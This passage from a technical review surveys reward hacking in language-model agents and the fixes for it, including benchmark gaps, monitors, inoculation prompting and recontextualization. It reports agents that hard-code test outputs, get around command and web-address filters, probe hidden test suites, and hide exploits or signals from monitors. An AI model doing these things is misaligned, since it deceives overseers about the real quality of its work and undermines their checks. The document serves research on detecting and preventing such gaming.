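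Another test is to block an exploit and see whether the agent finds a new one. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. But persistence alone is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, since the digital organisms that halted during tests also evolved a way past the improved test, over many generations of selection. An agent that switches methods within a single run, with its weights fixed, is more likely to be pursuing a goal, although it may have practised several methods in training.

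An adversary doesn't always produce a Goodhart effect. The break-in at Hugging Face raised no scores, so it did not cause any metric to diverge from the goal it was meant to measure.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

SpecBench, the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, tries to measure gaming without judging motives. It has 30 programming tasks, from a parser that takes about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel that takes about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The gap is the difference between the shares of tests passed:

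$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

OpenAI's Codex, the agent that wrote the first program, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The search program directing the work kept whichever version passed the most visible tests, so it kept the table instead of the genuine compiler. This is another case of selection favouring a causal exploit.

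Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Extra search did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 for one database task but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

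Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but Rogero notes that two other studies mostly found more gaming in more capable models. The measures differ enough to explain much of this. SpecBench counts any program that passes the simple tests and fails the combined ones, and models that program better write fewer of those. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most large gaps came from programs like the database, whose parts each worked but could not share information.

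The database is probably an extremal failure. In software that people write, passing the tests for each feature is a fair sign that the whole program works, but optimizing for those tests weakens the connection. The gap between visible and hidden test results can't prove this, because the hidden tests are also harder, so even an honest programmer of modest ability would pass more of the visible ones. To separate difficulty from gaming, researchers would need to compare programs written with and without access to the visible tests.

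SpecBench's hidden tests differ in kind from its visible ones, so the gap between scores on the two mixes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law with the other variants. Hidden tests drawn as a fresh sample of the same kind as the visible ones would show the regressional effect more cleanly, because any shortfall would then reflect luck and overfitting to particular tests.

Causal failures show up as a gap between visible and hidden test scores when the exploit works only on the visible tests, as the stored outputs did. If the same software ran both sets of tests, an agent that altered it could pass both and leave no gap. The gap also misses faults that neither set checks. Claude's C Compiler had passed a respected suite of more than 900 programs, all valid C. SpecBench revealed that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, a fault it detected only because its hidden tests happen to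 include some.

The gap does not show whether an agent is an adversary, since an agent acting from habit and one following a plan can get the same two scores. It is also least reliable against a capable adversary, which has a reason to find the hidden tests. Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite. An agent that succeeded at this could pass both sets of tests and have a gap of zero.

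## Classical fixes to the reward, the environment and the optimizer

Researchers proposed ways to prevent reward hacking long before language models could carry out tasks on a computer. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed ten preliminary ideas and warned that fully solving the problem seemed very difficult. They pointed out all the weaknesses in the table below except those of lookahead and blinding.

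| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | a second agent searches for behaviour that scores well but that people dislike | it must be more capable than the agent it checks |
| Model lookahead | the reward covers planned future states, so a plan to overwrite the reward function can lose points | it needs an agent with readable plans |
| Adversarial blinding | training keeps the agent from understanding how its reward arises | the agent may already know |
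| Careful engineering | testing, formal proofs and sandboxes remove bugs | some bugs will remain |
| Reward cap | the reward can't exceed a set maximum | a cleaning robot can still shut its eyes |
| Counterexample resistance | adversarial training hardens a learned reward against strange inputs | it covers only some exploits |
| Multiple rewards | the agent receives the average or the minimum of several rewards | one behaviour may fool them all |
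| Reward pretraining | designers fix the reward function before the agent can influence it | the function can't improve later |
| Variable indifference | the agent has no incentive to influence certain variables, such as the reward function | the right variables are hard to pick out |
| Trip wires | designers plant an exploit and watch for its use | a capable agent may recognize the trap |

Of the classical fixes, blinding, which hides from the agent how its reward is computed, works least well for language models, because they have read about graders before their training on tasks begins. o3 speculated about graders that its prompts never mentioned. Trip wires, which are deliberately planted opportunities to cheat, are now a standard research tool, used in benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench, but models increasingly suspect them.

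### Rewards for progress

Designers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a goal may never get there. Such a reward led Randløv and Alstrøm's agent to ride its bicycle in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that progress rewards are safe if they have a particular form. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which might rise as the bicycle nears the goal. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

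$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run continues. Every policy therefore receives the same extra total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Without discounting, a loop back to its starting point earns nothing extra. Klassen's correction to the chain of positions, which subtracts 3 points for each step backwards, has this form. Ng and colleagues also proved that any progress reward without this form will change the best policy in some environment.

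The theorem also covers language models, because the state can be the text so far. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1 point whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent can collect points forever by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function. If the developer instead uses the number of passing tests as the potential, breaking the function subtracts as many points as repairing it adds.

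However, this method, known as potential-based shaping, corrects only the rewards the designer added. It preserves the original reward's ranking, so if a table of twelve memorized prices earned full marks before, it still will. Assigning credit to individual steps also failed to prevent gaming in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, where the observed reward was faulty.

### Caps and ensembles

A cap works against exploits that bring in unusually large rewards, but the designer has to cap the right quantity. In the invented boat race described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing returned 364 points and circling returned 1,000. Capping the reward at 10 points per time step increases circling's advantage, because it halves the return from finishing to 182 and leaves circling at 1,000. Capping the total reward for the game at 400 points reduces the return from circling to 331, so finishing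 becomes the better choice.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives a language model a reward of 0 or 1, so the reward is already capped. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, extends this to tasks about speed, where a score could otherwise grow without limit. The reward is $c \cdot v$, where $c$ is 1 if the program's outputs are correct and $v$ is 1 if its speedup exceeds a threshold. An agent gains nothing by exaggerating a speedup that already passes the threshold, but it can still gain by faking one that just passes. A hard-coded answer also earns the same 1 as an honest answer. Models game pass/fail tests often enough to show that a cap doesn't stop them.

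An ensemble replaces one learned reward model with several and might use the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of five models overrates a bad answer with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it with probability $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000. But if 5% of bad answers fool every model, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, adding more models can't bring that probability below 5%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that, in language models, ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared errors.

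Graders that examine different kinds of evidence may share fewer errors. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to build web pages. When the judge worked from source code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the judge assessed recordings of the page as a program clicked buttons and filled in forms.

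### Treating the reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true objective:

$$P(R^* \mid R) \propto P(R \mid R^*)\, P(R^*)$$

Here $P(R^*)$ is the agent's prior belief about the objective, and $P(R \mid R^*)$ is the probability that a designer with that objective would write the reward $R$. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind.

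If the designer of the box-carrying robot was thinking only of rooms without vases, the reward would have worked equally well whether the true penalty for breaking a vase was 0 or 10. If the robot assigns equal probability to both, the expected penalty is 5, so it should take a detour that reduces its reward by 1. The original method can be more cautious, judging each plan by the worst of several plausible objectives.

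The agent also needs a set of possible objectives that includes the real one. For a robot, someone had to write that set down. A language model has learned from text what people usually want from a postage function, so it starts with a much better prior. But inverse reward design also assumes that the agent acts on its estimate of what the designer wants, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the stated score. Good inference therefore isn't enough. In METR's tests, o3 planned an exploit that it could recognize as against the user's intention.

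### Stopping early

If optimization helps at first and does harm later, the designer could stop it in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The paper describes each policy by its occupancy measure, $\eta$, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so the proxy and the true reward can both be drawn as arrows in the space of occupancy measures.

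Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the two arrows. Training starts by moving in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a limit, for example because the policy already takes some action every time, it has to turn and move along the boundary. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could be at an angle of up to $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward. The step is certain not to lower the true reward only if this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop when

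$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1}) - J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta\, \lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, leaving out any part that is the same for all policies. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half of its greatest possible rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, trees and random decision problems. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to be pessimistic because it protects against every reward within the angle $\theta$ that could be the true one.

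The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with the help of expert judgement. For a coding agent, experts might underestimate the angle because tests agree closely with quality in a sample of ordinary programs, none of which rewrites its tests. Developers could also only roughly approximate the agent's occupancy measure, because its possible states include every text it could read or write.

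HedgeTune, a looser version of early stopping from Khalaf and colleagues, works for language models when true scores are available for a sample of answers. But stopping early helps only if true reward rises at first, and in one of Wahi's examples it fell from the start.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Another way to limit the optimizer is to penalize it for moving away from a base policy that behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for this approach. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_{R^*}$ be the new policy's improvements over the base in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy would never do, then

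$$\Delta_{R^*} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, quantifies how much the two policies' occupancy measures differ. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6. A proxy improvement of 1 then guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5, but a proxy improvement of 0.5 does not guarantee any true improvement.

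Language-model training normally uses KL divergence instead, which penalizes behaviour that is rare in the base policy much less heavily. If the new policy visits a state ten times as often as the base policy, that state contributes $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average that defines KL and $10 - 1 = 9$ to the average that defines $\chi^2$. At a thousand times as often, the contributions are 6.9 and 999.

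The usual penalty also compares policies action by action, so it can miss consequences that build up over time. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the base policy but left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure responds to these unusual states.

The table shows the true reward under each penalty, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The two ways of comparing policies are equivalent for single chat replies.

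| Penalty | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Chat replies | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

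Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the COVID and glucose tasks, only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the base policy. In chat replies, the advantage of chi-squared over KL is small compared with the variation between training runs. These figures are also optimistic because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer normally couldn't measure true reward.

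A coding agent is more like the glucose policy than like a chatbot, because a small early change, such as opening the test file, can lead to a completely different run. An occupancy penalty is therefore the more promising kind for coding agents, but *Correlated Proxies* tested language models only on single replies.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution instead of picking the top answer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 10 are worthless exploits that receive the highest scores, and the scores rank the other 990 correctly. Picking the top answer always yields an exploit. Sampling from the top 100, a 10% quantilizer, yields an exploit 10% of the time and a good answer 90% of the time. If the value of each non-exploit answer is its percentile in the ranking, the average value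 is 0.49 for a random draw from all 1,000 answers, 0.85 for the quantilizer and 0 for the top answer.

A quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring 10% of a base distribution makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. Expected harm therefore rises at most tenfold, however badly the scores misjudge some answers. This guarantee is useful only if harmful answers are rare in the base distribution.

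### When the base model already games

Early stopping, divergence penalties and quantilizers are safest when the starting policy is harmless. A classical agent that starts with random actions rarely completes a complicated exploit, but it may also do little useful work. Language models are a better starting point in most respects, but they may already produce exploits.

Suppose a base model games a task with some probability, and training makes it always game the task but otherwise behave the same. The table shows the trained model's divergence from the base model, and how often a 10% quantilizer would return an exploit if exploits score highest.

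| Gaming in the base model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Exploits from the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 10% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 100% |

These methods are less effective at preventing gaming when the base model games more often. With a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, a model that always uses an exploit found in 1% of the base model's attempts incurs a penalty of 0.23. If the exploit raises the reward from 0 to 1, using it still increases the total reward after the penalty. Even if the base model uses the exploit only once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty is just 0.46.

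Cleaning up the base model may therefore help more than tuning the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues kept the rate of gaming near zero in one model by removing cheating solutions from its fine-tuning data.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Some exploits take several steps, and training reinforces the early steps only because of reward that arrives later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose breaking this connection. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, doesn't credit an action with the rewards that follow it. The action earns only its immediate reward, $r^I$, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

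$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made the programming step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

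In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from that summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality.

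MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that the programming model could still hard-code the expected outputs. The overseer must also judge an action before seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen model, the hidden signals came back.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how well MONA works with imperfect approval. In this grid puzzle, an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original study's data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the puzzle 91.5% of the time. Agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never gamed it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When a learned model provided the approval, Heath saw no gaming, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent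 for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may not have gamed the puzzle because it had barely learned to do anything.

For language models, MONA removes only the training incentive for multi-step exploits. An agent can still work one out from what it reads, without any change to its weights. Developers must also choose steps that an overseer can judge. If a single step is writing a whole program, the agent can include a table of memorized answers in that step.

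### Blocking shortcuts and isolating the grader

Of the classical fixes, isolating the grader carries over most directly to language-model agents. *Multi-step SWE* runs its checks in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work, so the agent can't alter the checking program. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, this kind of hardening, combined with other measures, removed most exploits.

Isolation doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer. Training tasks based on real software projects are especially vulnerable because somebody has usually published the repair. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team removed the branches, tags and links that led to later versions of a project, which can contain the repair. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect their copies of the project to the code-hosting site GitHub, or used other commands to download its history.

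The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It kept other internet access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. After inspecting transcripts by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the gaming.

That conclusion may not hold for long, because the rule depends on how a command is written. Claude Mythos 5 got past a filter on web addresses by splitting an address into fragments. Such a rule could also miss other routes. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents obtained reference solutions with Python's package installer and networking libraries. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that installed a published release of the testing tool pytest and inspected its source code for a fix. The Agent Lightning team disabled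 Git commands, hid the version history and blocked all outside connections except to approved services. This defence is stronger, but it removes access that the Qwen team considered necessary for ordinary work.

*The Verification Horizon* also describes experiments in which shortcuts remained after patching. The Qwen team removed later versions from project histories and blocked internet access where a task did not need it, then reviewed what its agents did in training.

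| Behaviour | Share of runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Wang and colleagues think tampering rarely succeeded because patching had reduced its advantage. But agents may tamper mostly when they are already failing, which would produce the same pattern. The figure for retrieving solutions is more convincing, because agents presumably look for solutions to hard problems too, yet the runs in which they retrieved one succeeded unusually often.

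The team then added a monitor that checked each run's commands, network use and edits, and penalized suspicious behavior. After each stretch of training, another model reviewed new runs for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the team added recurring ones to its list. On average across three benchmarks, successes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, and clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model trained without the monitor would have looked better on test results alone.

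The monitor both trained the model and counted its shortcuts, so an exploit it couldn't detect would have counted as a clean success. A separate reviewer would have provided better evidence.

### Whether any fixed grader can last

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving their graders. They want a grader to be scalable, faithful to what users want, and robust when models are optimized against it. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but measure only part of what a user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and more faithful but easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow to use at scale.

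The theoretical part of the argument, that reward hacking is inevitable, is too strong. It relies on a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that bad policies exist under most proxies but not that training will find them. It also relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide every interesting question about every other program's behaviour. But a grader can avoid this limit by requiring a machine-checkable proof and rejecting any program without one. This works when someone can write down exactly what the program should do, which is often the harder problem.

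The practical part is better supported, since new workarounds followed the Qwen team's first blocks. Rogero likewise finds that hardening reduces gaming but that no known fix reliably keeps up with more capable models. Attempts to improve a grader can also make it worse. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that graded whole software projects, partly because it sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to judge. Over four versions, the share of cases in which it picked the best of several projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

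### Verdicts on the classical fixes

"Untested" in this table means that none of the experiments described above tried the fix on language-model agents.

| Fix | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | carries over in part | the theorem covers text, but shaping leaves a faulty final grader unchanged |
| Reward caps | fails | models game tests that pay only 0 or 1 |
| Ensembles of reward models | carries over in part | they reduced reward hacking in language models, but shared errors remained |
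| Inverse reward design | carries over in part | o3 could infer what users wanted but still planned exploits |
| Hiding how the reward works | fails | o3 reasoned about graders that its prompts did not mention |
| Early stopping | carries over in part | HedgeTune works with a sample of true scores; the angle rule has worked only in small simulations |
| Penalties on actions | carries over in part | they prevented a collapse in chat replies, but are weak if the base model games often |
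| Penalties on occupancy | untested | they did best in four simulated environments |
| Quantilizers | untested | the guarantee weakens as exploits become more common in the base model |
| MONA | carries over in part | it stopped two-step exploits by Gemini models, but can't stop one-step exploits |
| Isolating the grader | carries over | it protects the grader from tampering, and hardening that included it removed most exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
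| Patching known shortcuts | carries over in part | the Qwen team's agents found new routes after the first blocks |

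## Training and instructing agents not to game

The classical fixes don't require the agent to understand anything. With a language model, a developer can also tell the agent not to game. This worked well in the sales task described earlier but not in METR's test of o3. In *Every Model Cheats*, instructions cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, but four models cheated more when given them.

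An instruction also works only in the prompts that contain it. To change an agent's default behaviour, developers have to train it, and several newer training methods depend on the model's ability to read and write.

### Penalizing what a monitor catches

The Qwen team's monitor penalized shortcuts it found in an agent's commands and edits. A monitor can also read the chain of thought, where agents often describe their exploits. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalizing exploits found there worked at first, but under strong training pressure their models kept gaming without mentioning it in their reasoning.

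A simple calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose that an exploit always passes the tests and earns 1, while honest work succeeds with probability $h$. The monitor flags exploits with probability $d$ and honest attempts with probability $f$, and each flag costs $P$. The exploit earns more on average when

$$1 - dP > h - fP, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad (d-f)\,P < 1-h$$

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of $h = 0.6$ before penalties, an exploit earns 1, and each flag from the monitor subtracts a penalty of $P = 1$. If the monitor wrongly flags honest work at a rate of $f = 0.02$, honest work earns 0.58 on average. An exploit that the model mentions in its reasoning, and that the monitor flags 95% of the time, earns only 0.05. An exploit that the model doesn't mention, flagged 10% of the time, earns 0.90, so training favors unmentioned exploits over honest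 work. A penalty above 5 would make honest work the better choice. But if the monitor flags unmentioned exploits no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough.

The model need not plan to conceal anything for this to happen, any more than Ofria's digital organisms did.

Penalizing the reasoning can also remove one way for the developer to find out what the model is doing. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credits the company for not training against the chain of thought.

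*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to detect gaming but does not penalize the attempts it flags. When the monitor flags an attempt, the paper's method, GRAFT, lets training change only a designated set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. The model therefore gets no extra reward for escaping detection. Deleting the parameters can also remove exploits that the monitor could not detect, perhaps because detected and undetected exploits rely on some of the same learned tendencies. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

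### Permitting the exploit during training

Gaming learned in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

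Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to game its training tasks could make a model more misaligned. They first fine-tuned a model on documents about exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. Once the model began to game these tasks, it did worse on all six of their tests for misalignment.

Their most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which works as follows:

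1. The developer picks out a behaviour that training might reward by mistake, such as ending a program before the tests can fail.
2. The developer adds text to the training prompts that permits or requests this behaviour. One version, reproduced in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), explains that the training run is looking for weak environments and that gaming them is helpful.
3. Training proceeds as usual. Exploits still earn reward, but the model now learns them as something it was asked to do.
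4. The developer removes the text before testing or releasing the model.

In Anthropic's experiments, a one-line prompt change of this kind reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model gamed its training tasks more than 99% of the time. The reward and the exploits were unchanged, so the reduction must have come from how the prompt described the exploits. A model's training text describes many people who break rules and tend to be untrustworthy in other ways too, but it also describes security testers, who break into buildings at the owner's request.

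*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of two papers that introduced the method, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt stating that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals. The prompt already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training put less pressure on it to make Spanish its default.

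A small calculation illustrates this explanation. Let the log-odds of gaming be $b + m\,x$, where $x$ is 1 if the training prompt contains the added text and 0 otherwise. Suppose that before training, the model games 1% of the time without the text ($b = -4.6$) and 90% of the time with it ($b + m = 2.2$). Training with the text present raises $b$ and $m$ equally until the model games 99% of the time ($b + m = 4.6$). The total rise is 2.4, so $b$ rises by 1.2, to −3.4. Without the text, the model then games about 3% of the time.

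| Text added during training | Gaming with this prompt before training | After training | Gaming once the text is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| a meaningless marker | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| a permission the model often ignores | 30% | 99% | 13% |
| a permission the model usually acts on | 90% | 99% | 3% |

Real networks have far more than two weights, and training need not divide the change equally between them. But the calculation agrees with the other founding paper, in which Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt elicits a behaviour before training, the better it protects against that behaviour afterwards.

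Anthropic's main result concerns the spread of misbehaviour, whereas Khalifa and colleagues measured gaming itself. They added a hint about the loophole to the training prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both models exploited the loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never when the hint was removed. The result is clear, but it comes from a single narrow task.

Giving a model the relevant beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents does not seem to be enough. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that this did not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, although Højmark and colleagues had used such documents to change how o3 wrote code.

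If a model responds to inoculation by gaming 99% of its training tasks, it gets little practice at solving them. A developer who wants the model to program better therefore still has to fix the tests.

### Changing the prompt between the attempt and the update

Azarbal and colleagues proposed a related method, recontextualization, in 2025. The model produces its attempts under a prompt that discourages gaming, and training then updates it as if it had been responding to a prompt that permits gaming. In the notation used earlier for policy gradients, each attempt $y$ at a task $x$ comes from

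$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c_{\text{discourage}})$$

but moves the weights in proportion to

$$(G - \bar{G})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_{\text{permit}})$$

The first prompt leaves fewer exploits for training to reinforce, so the model spends more of its attempts on honest work. The second links any remaining exploits to permission, as inoculation does, and also teaches the model to work honestly even when exploits are permitted.

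| Method | Prompt for the attempt | Prompt for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | neutral | neutral |
| Inoculation prompting | permits gaming | permits gaming |
| Recontextualization | discourages gaming | permits gaming |

Azarbal and colleagues found that recontextualization kept models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests, lie to users and flatter them, even though the faulty training signals were not improved. The method could also make a model less responsive to instructions in general, because the update rewards answers that don't fit the prompt attached to them.

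*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also changes the context of faulty feedback, by labelling prompts with the kind of evaluation that applies. Inoculation is meant to keep the effects of faulty feedback out of ordinary use, whereas these labels are meant to let training carry over, so that a model trained mostly under weak evaluation behaves as stronger evaluation would require. The only evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

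### Misbehaviour that returns under certain prompts

Inoculation teaches a model to misbehave in one context, so the misbehaviour may return when a later prompt resembles that context. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it after three remedies for emergent misalignment.

One remedy is to dilute bad training data with good, but the model can still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the bad data. GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked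 for answers in the form of a Python string. A second remedy is to train the model further on harmless conversations, but even after up to 10,000 of them, prompts resembling the bad data still triggered misaligned answers.

After inoculation, the model misbehaved again when it was given the prompt that had permitted the misbehaviour during training. Harmless prompts with a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, also brought the misbehaviour back. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it.

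These conditions matter for interpreting the Anthropic result. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation by fine-tuning models on insecure code, a Hitler persona and obvious lies, and other models wrote most of this data. Production reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own attempts, including its reasoning, which should make the problem smaller. The size of the effect also varies a lot. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) closely followed one of the experiments with lies and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 when the prompts were harmless.

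Two other studies suggest that models respond to more than the meaning of the permission. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced an ordinary phrase with an invented token and found that prompts negating the inoculation often still triggered misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces activations closer to those the inoculation produced. Similarity in activations predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording, so a developer can't find the dangerous prompts just by looking for similar text.

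Training coding agents with a prompt that only mildly permits gaming could be risky. Hu and colleagues used a prompt that makes passing the grading script the agent's only goal and the task description merely a guide. Users in a hurry write similar things, so they might accidentally trigger gaming in a model that learned to game under such wording. A prompt that openly asks for reward hacking is less likely to occur in ordinary use.

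*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further training step to repair inoculated models. This step puts the permission to misbehave back into the prompt and trains the model to answer as it does without that permission. Like recontextualization, this teaches good behaviour in a context that permits bad behaviour. The training would still have to generalize to prompts the developer didn't anticipate.

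### Why these methods need a language model

The CoastRunners boat had no prompt, so a designer could not use one to permit or forbid anything. A designer could have added an input that was on throughout training and off afterwards, but that input would have had no meaning before training. It corresponds to the meaningless marker in the table above, which halves gaming in the calculation, while an effective permission almost eliminates it.

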